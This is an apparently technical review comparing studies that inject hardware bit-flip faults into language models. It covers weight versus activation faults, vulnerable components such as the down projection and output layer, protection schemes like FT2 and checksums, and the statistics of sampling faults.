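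Results fell by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice tests and 3.2% on generated text. A fault does no harm in a multiple-choice test unless it makes another option score higher than the right one. In a written calculation, one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. In one of Yang's examples, the model should have added 6 to 31 to find someone's age but subtracted 6, so its final answer was 2 years instead of 14.

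Wrong answers took two forms. Some were fluent but contained a mistake, as when 25 chocolate bars became 5 and a bag of sweets weighed 1,800 grams instead of 2,600. Others were distorted, with repeated or meaningless tokens. Yang shows one made up entirely of exclamation marks. This may be because the exclamation mark is token 0 in Qwen's vocabulary, and software that picks the highest score usually returns the first entry when all scores are equal or "not a number".

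On GSM8K, weight faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, compared with 0.89% to 1.21% for activation faults. These figures must belong to Qwen2.5-7B, because activation faults distorted the output in fewer than 0.1% of runs with Falcon3-7B. A user would probably notice a row of exclamation marks but not a wrong number in a plausible calculation, so the most frequent effect of weight faults in Qwen was also the easier one to detect.

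### Expert routers, quantized weights and model size

In a mixture-of-experts model, each block has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router layer chooses a few of them for each token. Sun and colleagues compared a community-made model that uses two of eight experts per token with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Under weight faults, the mixture-of-experts model did better at translation and answering questions, but slightly worse on multiple-choice tests.

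The proposed explanation is how often tokens are routed to the faulty expert. If the router uses all eight experts equally, each newly generated token has a one-in-four chance of reaching the faulty one, so most generation steps avoid the fault. A multiple-choice prompt has many tokens, so some almost certainly pass through the faulty expert, and the resulting errors can change which experts later routers select.

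The multiple-choice result may be specific to that model. Huang and colleagues found the reverse with two Phi models from Microsoft. On ARC, a science test, weight faults lowered the mixture-of-experts version's score by 0.7 percentage points and the ordinary version's by 1.4.

Sun and colleagues also injected two-bit weight faults into the routers alone, during translation. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and at least one output token changed in 47.4% of those, or about 37% of all trials. Yet the translation quality scores BLEU and chrF++ fell by only 2.1% and 1.8%. Evidently, choosing a different expert often changes the wording without ruining the translation. Routers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters, according to Huang and colleagues, so random faults rarely hit them, and extra copies of them would take little memory.

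Quantization helped much more. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 8-bit and 4-bit weights kept nearly all their accuracy under weight faults on four multiple-choice tests, while the bfloat16 original lost some. Flipping two bits of a 4-bit integer moves it by at most 12 steps among its 16 possible values, so the weight stays within its normal range. The floating-point scale factors remain vulnerable.

Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between size and resilience in five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tested these models only on multiple-choice questions, so the result could differ for long answers. Every run also had one fault regardless of model size, so the comparison doesn't account for larger models receiving more faults. At the same fault rate per bit, the largest model would receive about 21 times as many weight faults as the smallest.

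### How fair is the comparison?

Weight faults always flip two bits, but this cannot explain why they distort more outputs than activation faults, because one of the two types of activation fault also flips two bits and still distorts far fewer. Two bits chosen at random from sixteen include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. Weight faults distorted a similar share of Qwen's outputs, 13.28%, and most of those distortions came from flips in the highest two bits, so apparently almost every weight fault that hit the top exponent bit ruined the answer. Two-bit activation faults are just as likely to hit that bit, but they distorted at most 1.21% of outputs, or about one for every ten such hits.

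Huang and colleagues provide an independent check by flipping a single bit in both weights and activations. They also separated prompt processing from the step that produces the first token, in which the model processes only the last prompt token. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points, calculated from their results for three models on nine multiple-choice and four generative tasks.

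| Task and stage of the fault | Activation fault | Weight fault |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, prompt | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Multiple choice, first token | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Generated answers, prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Generated answers, first token | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Weight faults do more harm than activation faults in three of the four cases. The exception is when a multiple-choice model produces its first token, where weight faults are much less harmful. This fits the explanation, because the faulty weight affects only a single row and there are no later passes for it to corrupt. Activation faults do more harm in this case possibly because activations tend to be larger than weights, so the same flip in the exponent creates a larger error.

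A more serious objection is that the usual ECC detects a two-bit weight fault, although it cannot correct it. The driver then terminates the affected application, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. The measured damage therefore applies to memory without ECC, to the rarer multi-bit errors that go undetected, and to weights that were already wrong when the memory calculated their check bits.

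Sun and colleagues advise designers of large computers to focus on protecting memory rather than reducing computational errors. For GPUs with working ECC, that advice does not follow from the experiments, because they measure the harm per fault but not how many faults of each kind reach the model.

The activation faults may also be milder than those defective hardware would cause. In the GPU defects simulated by Tung and colleagues, wrong values often appeared at regular intervals in the output, such as every eighth or sixteenth position. Defects in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the results from one of the GPU's processor units. These defects were permanent, so they would affect every pass. A worn arithmetic unit can therefore cause errors that are both widespread and persistent, as the more harmful weight faults were in the language models.

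### FT2: limits taken from the first token

Members of the same group had already developed a way to protect against activation faults, again assuming that ECC protects the memory. Their method, *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues), adapts the range limits that Ranger uses in image classifiers.

Ranger needs training data to set its limits. For language models, that data may not be available, and collecting the limits took up to 217.5 hours on an NVIDIA A100. Limits from a different dataset made 1.09% to 1.81% of OPT-6.7B's previously correct answers wrong, even with no faults.

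FT2 records the smallest and largest output of each protected layer while the model produces the first token. This pass covers the whole prompt, so it gives a fair idea of the values to expect. The tool then doubles both values and uses them as limits for all later tokens. Without this margin, the limits cut off normal values and produced more wrong answers than no protection. Even a 25% margin removed most of the problem.

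FT2 protects only the layers its design rule marks as critical, such as O and the last feed-forward projection. Which layers need protection also depends on the type of error. In the critical layers of OPT-6.7B, most outputs lie between −1 and 1, where flipping the top exponent bit usually gives a huge but finite number. In the other layers, more outputs have a magnitude between 1 and 2, where the same flip gives "not a number" (NaN). FT2 replaces NaN with zero, and the residual connection still supplies the token's earlier information. A huge finite number would overwhelm that information, so FT2 has to clip it before it spreads.

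Like Ranger, FT2 clips values to the limit instead of setting them to zero, because language models have some very large normal activations, such as values in the thousands in a down projection of Vicuna-7B.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on two question-answering datasets and GSM8K, using only questions that the models answered correctly when no fault was present. For comparison, they reimplemented three earlier methods, including Global Clipper and MaxiMals, which are range limits designed for vision transformers.

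| Protection | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | 0.81% |
| FT2, limits from the first token | 0.25% |
| FT2, limits from training data | 0.20% |

FT2 reduced silent corruption by an average of 92.92% compared with no protection. It increased running time by 3.42% on average and 8.91% in the worst case, and needed at most 512 bytes to store the limits. MaxiMals did poorly on the Llama and Qwen models because it leaves the up projection unprotected. Leaving out that protection matters more than the source of the limits, since limits from training data improved FT2 only slightly.

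FT2 applies no range limits while the model generates the first token and only replaces "not a number" codes. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable because a random fault rarely falls within the first pass and the first token is often an unimportant word such as "the". In a multiple-choice test, however, the first token is the answer. Huang and colleagues found that activation faults at that step did the most damage, and FT2 would have no limits to apply until the answer was complete.

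If a weight fault were present from the start, the first pass would already contain the oversized values, so FT2 would record them as normal and set its limits too high to catch them later.

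## LLMFI, 2026: block by block and component by component

Huang and colleagues used LLMFI, a fault injector they built for language models, to examine the first-token stage, which FT2 leaves without range limits. The tool can flip a bit in a chosen component of a chosen block, at a chosen stage of generation.

### Choosing the place and the moment

LLMFI tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters, 32 blocks), DeepSeek-7B (6.9 billion, 30 blocks) and Google's Gemma-7B (8.5 billion, 28 blocks), all in float16. It used 13 tasks: seven in reasoning, two multilingual, two in mathematics and two in programming. Each trial flipped one bit, and each question had ten trials.

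LLMFI separates inference into three stages: prompt processing, the first token and the decode loop. Ordinary software produces the first token in the same pass that processes the prompt. Separating the two makes it possible to tell whether a fault does harm through the cache or by changing the answer directly.

A fault can lower accuracy only on questions the model would otherwise get right. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short text, activation faults at the first token lowered the three models' average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%. On the multilingual test MMMLU, where the models average 43.6% without faults, the same kind of fault lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

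In longer answers, the harm depends on which token the fault hits. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth decoding step from 4 to 64. At most of these steps, Phi still solved the problem almost every time, but at two of them up to 10% of the answers were wrong. They suspect such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in the calculation.

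### The last blocks are slightly weaker

In the block-by-block experiment, Huang and colleagues injected activation faults at the first-token stage, keeping the component, the position within it and the flipped bit the same in every block. The table shows Phi's results on ARC, the science test.

| Location of the fault | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 85.20% | – |
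| One of the first 29 blocks | 81.26–82.21% | 3.0–3.9 |
| One of the last three blocks | 80.16–80.39% | 4.8–5.0 |

With ten trials for each of roughly 1,170 questions, chance should shift these accuracies by only about 0.2 points, so the drop at the end is probably real. The other two models also lost more accuracy when the fault was in their last three or four blocks. In ReaLM, the earlier blocks were slightly more fragile, but the faults there occurred while the model was processing the prompt.

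Huang and colleagues explain the drop by how much computation remains after the fault. Many later blocks can still reduce an error from an early block, whereas an error from one of the last blocks goes almost straight to the output. They attribute the correction to nonlinear functions and residual connections. Residual connections alone cannot remove an error, though, because they carry it forward unchanged.

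Attention may help repair the damaged vector. At the first-token stage, the cached keys and values of all the earlier tokens are still correct, so every later block can add correct information from them. It fits this idea that Phi's ARC accuracy under faults rose from 78.46% to 81.76% when the prompt contained ten worked examples instead of none, while its accuracy without faults stayed about the same.

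The profile is too flat to help much in choosing which blocks to protect. If faults hit all 32 blocks equally often, the last three, which make up 9% of the blocks, would account for 11% to 15% of the lost accuracy. The results could also differ for another component or bit.

### The down projection and the question of dimension

Fault sensitivity differs more between components than between blocks. Huang and colleagues compared the components of each model's last block on BoolQ, and the down projection (Down) was the most vulnerable to faults in all three models.

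| Model | No fault | Fault at a random place in any block | Fault in the last block's Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 79.35% | 76.78% |
| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 77.75% | 72.13% |
| Gemma | 85.01% | 81.30% | 74.58% |

The combined Gate and Up projections, which widen the vector, were the most resilient component. The query, key and value projections and the normalization step had intermediate resilience.

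LLMFI attributes this order to changes in vector width. It argues that widening a vector spreads an error over more numbers and averages it out, while narrowing the vector concentrates it. But LLMFI flips a bit in a component's result after the multiplication has finished, so an error in Down's result does not pass through the narrowing. Errors in Gate and Up do pass through it, yet those components proved the most resilient.

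The dimension rule also depends on how programmers store the weights. Phi stores the query, key and value projections (Q, K and V) as a single matrix that widens the vector from 3,072 to 9,216 numbers. DeepSeek stores them as three matrices that each keep the dimension at 4,096. The calculation is the same either way, so the storage format should not change an error's effect.

A rival explanation is that Down adds its result to the main vector just before a normalization step. The output projection of attention (O) helps to distinguish the two explanations, because it also adds its result to the main vector but usually has the same input and output dimensions. In LLaMA-2-7B, O has the same shape as Q, K and V. The table compares both explanations with the results of ReaLM (Xie et al.) and *FT2* (Sun, Zhu et al.).

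| Component in LLaMA-type models | Effect on dimension | Adds directly to the main vector | Fragile in ReaLM (8-bit inputs) | Fragile in FT2 (float16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, K | none | no | no | no |
| V | none | no | no | yes |
| O | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Gate | widens | no | no | no |
| Up | widens | no | no | yes |
| Down | narrows | yes | yes | yes |

Dimension cannot explain why O is fragile when Q and K are not. The direct path to the main vector fully explains the ReaLM results but only partly explains the float16 results, where V and Up are fragile too. The outputs of V and Up reach the main vector through only a few more steps, none of which firmly limits the size of an error.

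A calculation with invented numbers shows why a fault in Up can still do less harm than one in Down. Suppose the main vector has 3,072 entries of about 1, and a fault adds 1,000 to one of Up's results. The block multiplies that result by a matching gate value, which is often small. If the gate value is 0.1, the error falls to 100. If Down's weights are about 0.02, each of the 3,072 entries then changes by about 2, and the squared changes add up to about 12,000. The same error of 1,000 in one of Down's results changes only one entry, but the squared change is 1,000,000.

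With a gate value of 1, however, each entry would change by about 20, and the squares of these changes would add up to 1.2 million. Spreading the error over many entries does not reduce its total size, so in this example all the protection comes from the small gate value.

Down's weakness in the last block must come from the corrupted entry itself, which adds a large wrong amount to many of the tokens' scores. Normalization cannot be the cause, because only the final normalization and the output layer come after this block. All three models use RMSNorm, which divides the whole vector by a single number. This scales every token's score by the same factor, so the highest score remains the highest. In earlier blocks, normalization adds to the damage by shrinking the correct entries before the next multiplication.

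Training experiments support the idea of a direct path. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that faults in V, the attention output and the feed-forward part remained visible as abnormally large values when the block next wrote to its main vector, while softmax greatly weakened faults in the queries and keys. Yet the query and key faults changed the final training loss the most, so a fault can do lasting harm during training without causing a conspicuous error.

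### Faults in the key-value cache

Huang and colleagues also flipped bits directly in the stored key-value cache. On ARC, these faults lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, while weight faults during prompt processing lowered it by 1.29 and 1.38. Keys and values were about equally sensitive.

Fault sensitivity varied much more between layers of the cache. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in layer 9. The researchers suggest that some layers collect more of the context than others, so a layer's sensitivity depends less on its position in the network than on what its attention does.

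The size of this gap is uncertain. The two accuracies match scores of 99 and 88 out of 120 questions, so the sample may be small. Even layer 8 lost more accuracy than the average for Phi's whole cache, which suggests that the two tests used different questions or different faults.

Research on compressing the cache also finds isolated sensitive layers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and counted how often a model changed its decision to refuse a request. The most sensitive layer was layer 12 in Phi-3.5-mini, layer 1 in DeepSeek-7B and layer 0 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the Qwen model, compressing layer 0's cache changed 68.8% of the decisions, compared with 2.1% for layer 14.

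It is less clear whether a model's sensitive layers stay the same from task to task. *KVTuner* (2025) measured the errors that compression caused in attention and layer outputs, and found the same sensitive layers across different prompts. *DepthKV* (2026) removed part of the cache from one layer at a time, and the layers where this most reduced summary quality differed between datasets as well as between models. Compression changes many cached numbers slightly, so neither result transfers directly to a single flipped bit.

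The key-value cache can also preserve an error that began in a computation. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, injected activation faults into four language models with the cache on and off. Fewer faults changed the output with the cache off, when the model recomputed all keys and values at every step.

Low sensitivity per flip can still lead to many failures if many users share one cache. Services often give every request the same opening instructions and store a single copy of the keys and values for them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped one bit in such a copy for Qwen3-8B. They chose the highest fraction bit, which changes a bfloat16 number by at most half its size, and repeated the test at 30 random places.

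| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% |

At the MMLU-Pro rate, one uncorrected flip would make about 380 of every 10,000 otherwise correct answers wrong for as long as the damaged copy stayed in use. Part of this is due to the instability of the answers themselves, since processing the requests in different groups was enough alone to make 1.5% of them wrong. Nearly all the errors were on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong without any fault.

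### Bit positions and number formats

A fault's effect depends at least as much on which bit flips as on which component it hits. When faults flipped the top exponent bit during prompt processing, Phi scored 62.8% on BoolQ, barely above the roughly 62% it would get by always answering "yes".

That one bit accounts for almost all the average damage. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits it one time in sixteen, so it should add a sixteenth of the 21.2-point drop, or 1.3 points, to the average loss. The measured average loss for random activation faults at the same stage was also 1.3 points. Flips at another bit position left accuracy at 92.89%, well above Phi's normal 84.00%, so the bit-position test probably used fewer or different questions.

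Because integers have no exponent bits, Huang and colleagues tried computing Phi's down projections in 8-bit integers while keeping everything else in float16. They again injected activation faults at the first token.

| Test | No fault, float16 | No fault, 8-bit Down | Fault, float16 | Fault, 8-bit Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.20% | 84.39% | 81.76% | 83.01% |
| BoolQ | 84.00% | 82.93% | 79.35% | 81.74% |

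At realistic fault rates, this change lowers the overall score. On ARC it lowers the score by 0.81 points in runs without a fault and raises it by 1.25 points in runs with one, so it helps overall only if faults affect more than 39% of answers. On BoolQ the threshold is 31%. The researchers point out that a more accurate method of converting the weights could reduce the loss in fault-free runs.

### Repeating the first token and checking selected multiplications

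Since activation faults are most harmful at the first token, Huang and colleagues also propose generating that token twice and starting again if the two results differ. The second attempt reuses the cache and processes only the last prompt token, which adds 3.37% to the time to the first token. This check caught 82.20% of the activation faults that lowered accuracy. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, which both attempts read. A weight fault would also affect both attempts.

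LLMFI also proposes protecting only O and Down with checksums, which compare sums of a multiplication's result with sums predicted from its inputs. It selects these components by the dimension rule, which covers multiplications that preserve or reduce dimension. But applied literally to DeepSeek, the rule would also include Q, K and V, raising the protected share of the work from 31% to 55%. Selecting the components whose output goes directly to the main vector would include only O and Down.

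Protecting the two projections recovered 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy lost to faults, with the lowest recovery for Gemma on programming problems and the highest for Phi on GSM8K. The two projections account for 30.56% of the matrix-multiplication work in Phi, 30.57% in DeepSeek and 32.14% in Gemma. The test protected both projections together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

The recovered share also depends on how often faults hit each component. If the experiment divided its faults equally between four multiplications (the combined QKV projection, O, the combined Gate and Up projection, and Down), O and Down would receive half of them. On hardware where faults occur in proportion to the amount of computation, O and Down would receive less than a third, and protecting them would recover only about 66% to 80% of the lost accuracy.

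The 31% to 32% is a share of arithmetic operations, which Huang and colleagues use in place of measured overhead, and the two can differ considerably. Their check adds up the rows of the input and multiplies the total by the weights, which requires as much multiplication as processing one extra token. For a 500-token prompt, that is 0.2% more multiplication. When the model generates a single answer token by token, the check doubles the multiplication, unless the designers switch to the other kind of checksum, which adds up the weights in advance. Checking also requires extra memory reads, which a count of operations leaves out.

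Altenbernd and colleagues did measure running time with checksums on the linear layers of three Qwen2.5 models. The checks added about 6% to 13%, depending on the model and the length of the answer, not counting the time needed to calculate how much rounding error to allow. If that overhead shrank in proportion to the amount of computation checked, checking only O and Down would add about 2% to 4%.

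## GPU instruction faults, 2026, and why studies disagree about the weakest layer

PyTorch hooks give researchers access to a layer's weights, inputs and finished outputs, but not to the addresses, counters and intermediate results that a GPU handles. Chai and colleagues reached these by flipping bits in individual GPU instructions while running six language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. They found that the final output layer was the most fragile component and normalization the least, which seems to contradict the other studies of language models.

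### Flipping bits inside a running program

The models were two sizes each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3. The injection tool, NVBitFI, first records which instructions a fault-free run executes. It then selects one, flips a bit in a register that the instruction uses, and lets the program continue. A register, which is a 32-bit storage slot next to the arithmetic units, may hold an activation, a weight or a memory address.

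This method can corrupt values that never appear as the output of a layer. Llama3.2 and Qwen3, for example, run attention as a single fused program called FlashAttention. It keeps its intermediate results in registers, so a hook can change only the final result.

The method is also slow. Summarizing one text took trillions of instructions. Cavagnero and colleagues used the same tool on image classifiers and report that a single injection can take minutes. Chai and colleagues spent about 250 hours on 30,000 injections for their comparison of components, or 30 seconds each. When they compared tasks, they used only one question or text from each dataset. A different question or text could give different failure rates, as one crowded scene of horses did for the object detector Tiny YOLO.

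### Crashes, wrong addresses and wrong numbers

With one fault per run, roughly 15% to 30% of runs crashed, hung or produced a wrong output, depending on the model. With eight faults per run, more than 75% did. If the faults acted independently, eight of them would cause about 73% to 94% of runs to fail, so the measured rates are compatible with independence.

Crashes and hangs were far more common than silent corruption. At most bit positions, between 10% and 33% of flips stopped the program, while no more than about 1% silently changed the output. The exception was bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, where silent corruption reached 23.4% of flips in GPT2 and 24.2% in Llama3.2. As the number of faults per run grew, silent corruption increased only slowly, probably because many runs crashed before they could produce a wrong answer.

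More than 90% of the crashes came from illegal memory accesses. A flipped bit can move an address outside the program's memory or misalign it, so that it no longer points to the start of a number. Misalignment may explain why flips in the lowest bit stopped the program in over 26% of runs, compared with about 17% for the low bits in general. Flipping the lowest bit can make an address odd, and two-byte and four-byte numbers cannot start at odd addresses.

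Some wrong addresses corrupt the output silently instead of causing a crash. Of 200 silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues traced, 178 came from wrong numbers and 22 from wrong addresses. In one case, the GPU computed the right value but stored it in the wrong place. After such an error, the intended location keeps its old contents, and the value may overwrite something else. Experiments that flip only weights and activations can therefore imitate about nine tenths of the silent corruptions in this sample, but none of the crashes caused by wrong addresses.

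Bit shifts, logical operations and address calculations failed most often, but they were rare. Floating-point additions and matrix multiplications were much more common and fairly robust. The researchers estimated each model's overall failure rate by multiplying each instruction type's failure rate by its share of the program and adding up the results. The estimates were within 24% of the measured rate for five models and within 30% for Qwen3-1.7B, so weighting sensitivity by exposure works reasonably well here, although it tends to overestimate the failure rate.

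### Counting only the faults that changed a component's output

To compare components, Chai and colleagues checked each layer's activations against those of a fault-free run and identified where the fault had taken effect. They then calculated

$$V=\frac{\text{number of wrong model outputs}}{\text{number of cases in which the component's output deviated}}$$

The final output layer, which programmers call lm_head, had the highest value in all six models, with more than 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention and the feed-forward part were at about 0.03 to 0.06, and LayerNorm was generally below 0.02. (The researchers use "LayerNorm" for the normalization steps of all six models, although Llama3.2 and Qwen3 use RMSNorm.)

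This ratio counts only faults that change a component's output, so it differs from the chance that a random fault there causes a wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 faults hit each of two components, A and B. In A, 200 faults change the output and 20 of those lead to a wrong answer, so *V* is 0.10. In B, 900 change the output and 45 of those lead to a wrong answer, so *V* is 0.05. A's *V* is twice B's, even though faults in B cause more than twice as many wrong answers.

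The output layer's position probably explains much of its fragility. No later step can weaken an error there, and an error that makes one token's score enormous is enough to make the model choose that token. The other three studies injected faults only inside the transformer blocks, so they could not have found this weakness. The output layer is also a large target in small models, using about 31% of GPT2's weights and 12% of Llama3.2-3B's, based on the vector widths and vocabulary sizes in the paper.

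The layer profiles had isolated peaks. Layer 0 of Llama3.2-3B came close to 0.3 and later layers were much lower, while no layer of Llama3.2-1B exceeded 0.1. GPT2-large also peaked near 0.3, and its fragile layers included 0 to 2, 13, 21, 23 and 27. Most layers in the two Qwen3 models stayed below 0.05, with local peaks at layer 18 in the smaller model and layer 24 in the larger one.

Chai and colleagues conclude that as models in a family get larger, the profile keeps its shape but its peaks get higher. The Qwen3 results fit this poorly, because the two models' profiles peak at different layers even though both models have 28 layers.

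### Four studies of language models compared

| Study | Where the faults were | Dose | Outcome measure | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (ReaLM) | 32-bit results of 8-bit matrix multiplications | a bit error rate, usually for bit 30 only | accuracy, perplexity or summary quality | O and the last feed-forward projection; earlier blocks slightly weaker |
| Sun and colleagues | weights and results of matrix multiplications | one fault per run, with one or two flipped bits | final answers and text quality | weights, compared with activations |
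| Huang and colleagues (LLMFI) | results, weights and key-value cache | usually one flipped bit per run | accuracy | down projection; last three or four blocks |
| Chai and colleagues | registers used by GPU instructions | one to eight flipped bits per run | crashes and wrong outputs; for components, wrong outputs per deviation | output layer; layer 0 in Llama3.2-3B |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies group components differently. Chai and colleagues treat the feed-forward part as a single component. In LLMFI, its projections are separate, and Gate and Up are the most resilient while Down is the least. The feed-forward part could therefore get a moderate score overall even if Down is fragile.

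The kind of fault can also reverse the ranking of layers. In their 2025 study of permanent weight faults, Ruospo and colleagues report that LeNet's convolution layers were weaker than its fully connected ones, the opposite of what earlier research had found for transient errors.

### Early blocks or late blocks

ReaLM found that faults in earlier blocks did slightly more harm, but LLMFI found that the last few blocks were the weakest. The stage at which the faults occurred could explain both results, though neither paper makes this argument.

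Suppose a model with 32 blocks processes a 500-token prompt. A fault in the first block's down projection corrupts one token's vector, and the 31 later blocks all compute that token's keys and values from the corrupted vector, so other tokens can pick up the error in any of those blocks. The same fault in the last block has no later blocks to affect. It matters only if it hits the last of the 500 tokens, because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone.

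In its block-by-block comparison, ReaLM injected faults during prompt processing, so late blocks had this advantage. For its comparison, LLMFI injected them at the first-token stage, so every fault hit the vector that determines the answer, and few later steps remained to weaken errors in late blocks.

The argument is weaker for the perplexity test that Xie and colleagues used with LLaMA-2-7B, because that test scores the model's prediction at every position. A fault in the last block spoils one prediction, whereas a fault in the first can spoil that prediction and later ones. Early blocks should still be more sensitive to faults than late ones, but by a smaller margin.

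In the instruction-level experiments, faults could fall at any point in the run, so both effects may contribute. They could produce weak layers at either end of a model, but they do not explain why layer 0 stands out so much in Llama3.2-3B and not in the 1B version. Chai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more attention heads or wider vectors, which give errors more ways to spread. But Llama3.2-3B has fewer heads than the 1B model (24 instead of 32). Its vectors are wider (3,072 numbers instead of 2,048), but Qwen3-1.7B shows no comparable peak even though its vectors are twice as wide as those of Qwen3-0.6B.

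### Normalization limits an error and erases everything else

Xie and colleagues attribute the fragility of O and Down to normalization, whereas Chai and colleagues found normalization to be the most robust component and credit it with suppressing large errors. The first result concerns errors that enter a normalization step from outside, and the second concerns faults within the step.

The table below shows what RMSNorm does to an error that enters from outside. The vector has 3,072 entries, as in Llama3.2-3B. One entry is corrupted, and the other entries and the learned gains are all 1.

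| Corrupted entry before | Corrupted entry after | Each correct entry after | Correct entries' share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 97% |
| 100 | 48.5 | 0.48 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 55.3 | 0.055 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 55.4 | 0.000055 | 0.0000003% |

As in the ReaLM example, RMSNorm limits the corrupted entry by shrinking the whole vector. The limit here is 55.4, the square root of 3,072, and a very large error shrinks the other entries almost to zero. The turning point is an error of about 55, when the corrupted entry contributes as much to the squared length as all the correct entries together. An error of 10 passes through almost unchanged and barely shrinks the other entries.

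A fault in the normalization result is usually milder. That result goes only into the next attention or feed-forward part, while the main vector bypasses normalization through a residual connection. One wrong normalized entry leaves the other entries and the main vector correct. The error does serious damage only if it makes that part's output very large, because the block then adds the output to the main vector.

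A fault in the scaling factor affects every normalized entry, but it is often harmless. If the factor becomes far too small, the next part receives values close to zero and adds little to the main vector, so the token keeps its earlier information. A factor that is far too large can make the next part's output overwhelm the main vector.

Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the outputs of normalization and found intermediate rather than high resilience. They tested only the last block, where few later steps could correct the errors.

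Chai and colleagues also suggest that the type of normalization explains why GPT2 was slightly more resilient than the much larger Qwen3-1.7B. GPT2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it rescales the vector, and Qwen3's RMSNorm does not. Subtracting the mean makes almost no difference to a single huge error. In a vector with *n* entries, RMSNorm limits the corrupted entry to √*n* and LayerNorm limits it to √(*n* − 1), or 27.71 and 27.69 for GPT2's 768 entries. The comparison also counts crashes, and normalization cannot prevent those caused by bad memory addresses. Differences between the models' GPU programs are a more likely cause.

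### How much of a layer profile is chance

A failure rate *p* measured with *n* independent injections has a 95% margin of error of about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Chai and colleagues injected 5,000 faults into each model for their layer profiles. If these were spread evenly over 28 layers, each layer would get about 179, and a rate of 5% would have a margin of ±3.2 percentage points. The vulnerability ratio excludes masked faults, so it is based on fewer cases. If half were masked, the margin would widen to ±4.5 points.

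The peak at layer 0 of Llama3.2-3B is probably too high to be due to chance. Even with only 45 counted cases, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about ±13 points, so the true rate would probably be above 15%.

The local peaks in the Qwen3 models are less convincing. If all 28 layers had a true rate of 5% and 179 counted cases each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 8%, and the peak would probably be at a different layer if the experiment were repeated. Chance could therefore explain why the peak is at layer 18 in one model and layer 24 in the other.

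Chance could also explain some of the reported differences between model sizes. Chai and colleagues report that the components of Llama3.2-3B were 14.63% more vulnerable overall than those of Llama3.2-1B. If both rates were near 5%, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 0.85 points, even if all 5,000 faults in each model counted. That margin is 17% of the rate, which is larger than the reported difference. In GPT2 and Qwen3, the larger models were less vulnerable by 43.75% and 46.26%, and these differences are harder to attribute to chance.

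The formula covers only the random choice of faults. If an experiment uses a single question, more injections make the estimate for that question more precise but do not show whether another question would produce the same profile.

### How many injections a layer profile needs

A sample can be large enough for a whole network and still be useless for its individual layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023), demonstrated this with ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers. They calculated the number of injections from

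$$n=\frac{N}{1+e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

where *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the desired margin and *t* is 2.58 for 99% confidence. When nobody knows the failure rate in advance, *p* = 0.5 is the safest assumption, because it gives the largest sample.

A margin of error of one percentage point for the whole network requires 16,625 fault injections, but the first layer has so few weights that it receives only 27 of them. Sampling every layer separately to the same precision takes 307,650 injections. The researchers checked these methods against an exhaustive test of all 17 million possible faults, which took 37 days. The margin averaged 1.57 points across the layers with the network-wide sample and 0.19 with the separate samples.

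Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023) reached a similar conclusion for a U-Net in *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*. Random injections and a badly designed statistical sample both missed some of the network's critical features. A properly designed sample measured the criticality of each layer and bit position to within one point at 99% confidence, using 0.07% of the possible faults.

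The assumption that half of all faults are harmful is very pessimistic. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues found that only 1.16% of faults in ResNet-20 caused a wrong prediction. They start with a small sample of injections, use its failure rate to calculate how many more they need, and repeat until the margin of error is small enough.

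| Test of ResNet-20, at 99% confidence for samples | Injections |
|---|---|
| Every possible fault | 17,174,144 |
| Whole network to within 1 point, fixed sample | 16,625 |
| Every layer to within 1 point, fixed samples | 307,650 |
| Every layer to within 1 point, iterative | 15,416 |
| Every layer to within 0.1 points, iterative | 1,102,509 |

The iterative method profiles all 20 layers with fewer injections than the fixed sample needs for one overall figure. But a margin of error of one percentage point is almost as large as the network's 1.16% failure rate. With that margin, the method can identify a layer that fails 10% of the time, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 1.5% one. That requires a margin closer to 0.1 points, which takes about 70 times as many injections.

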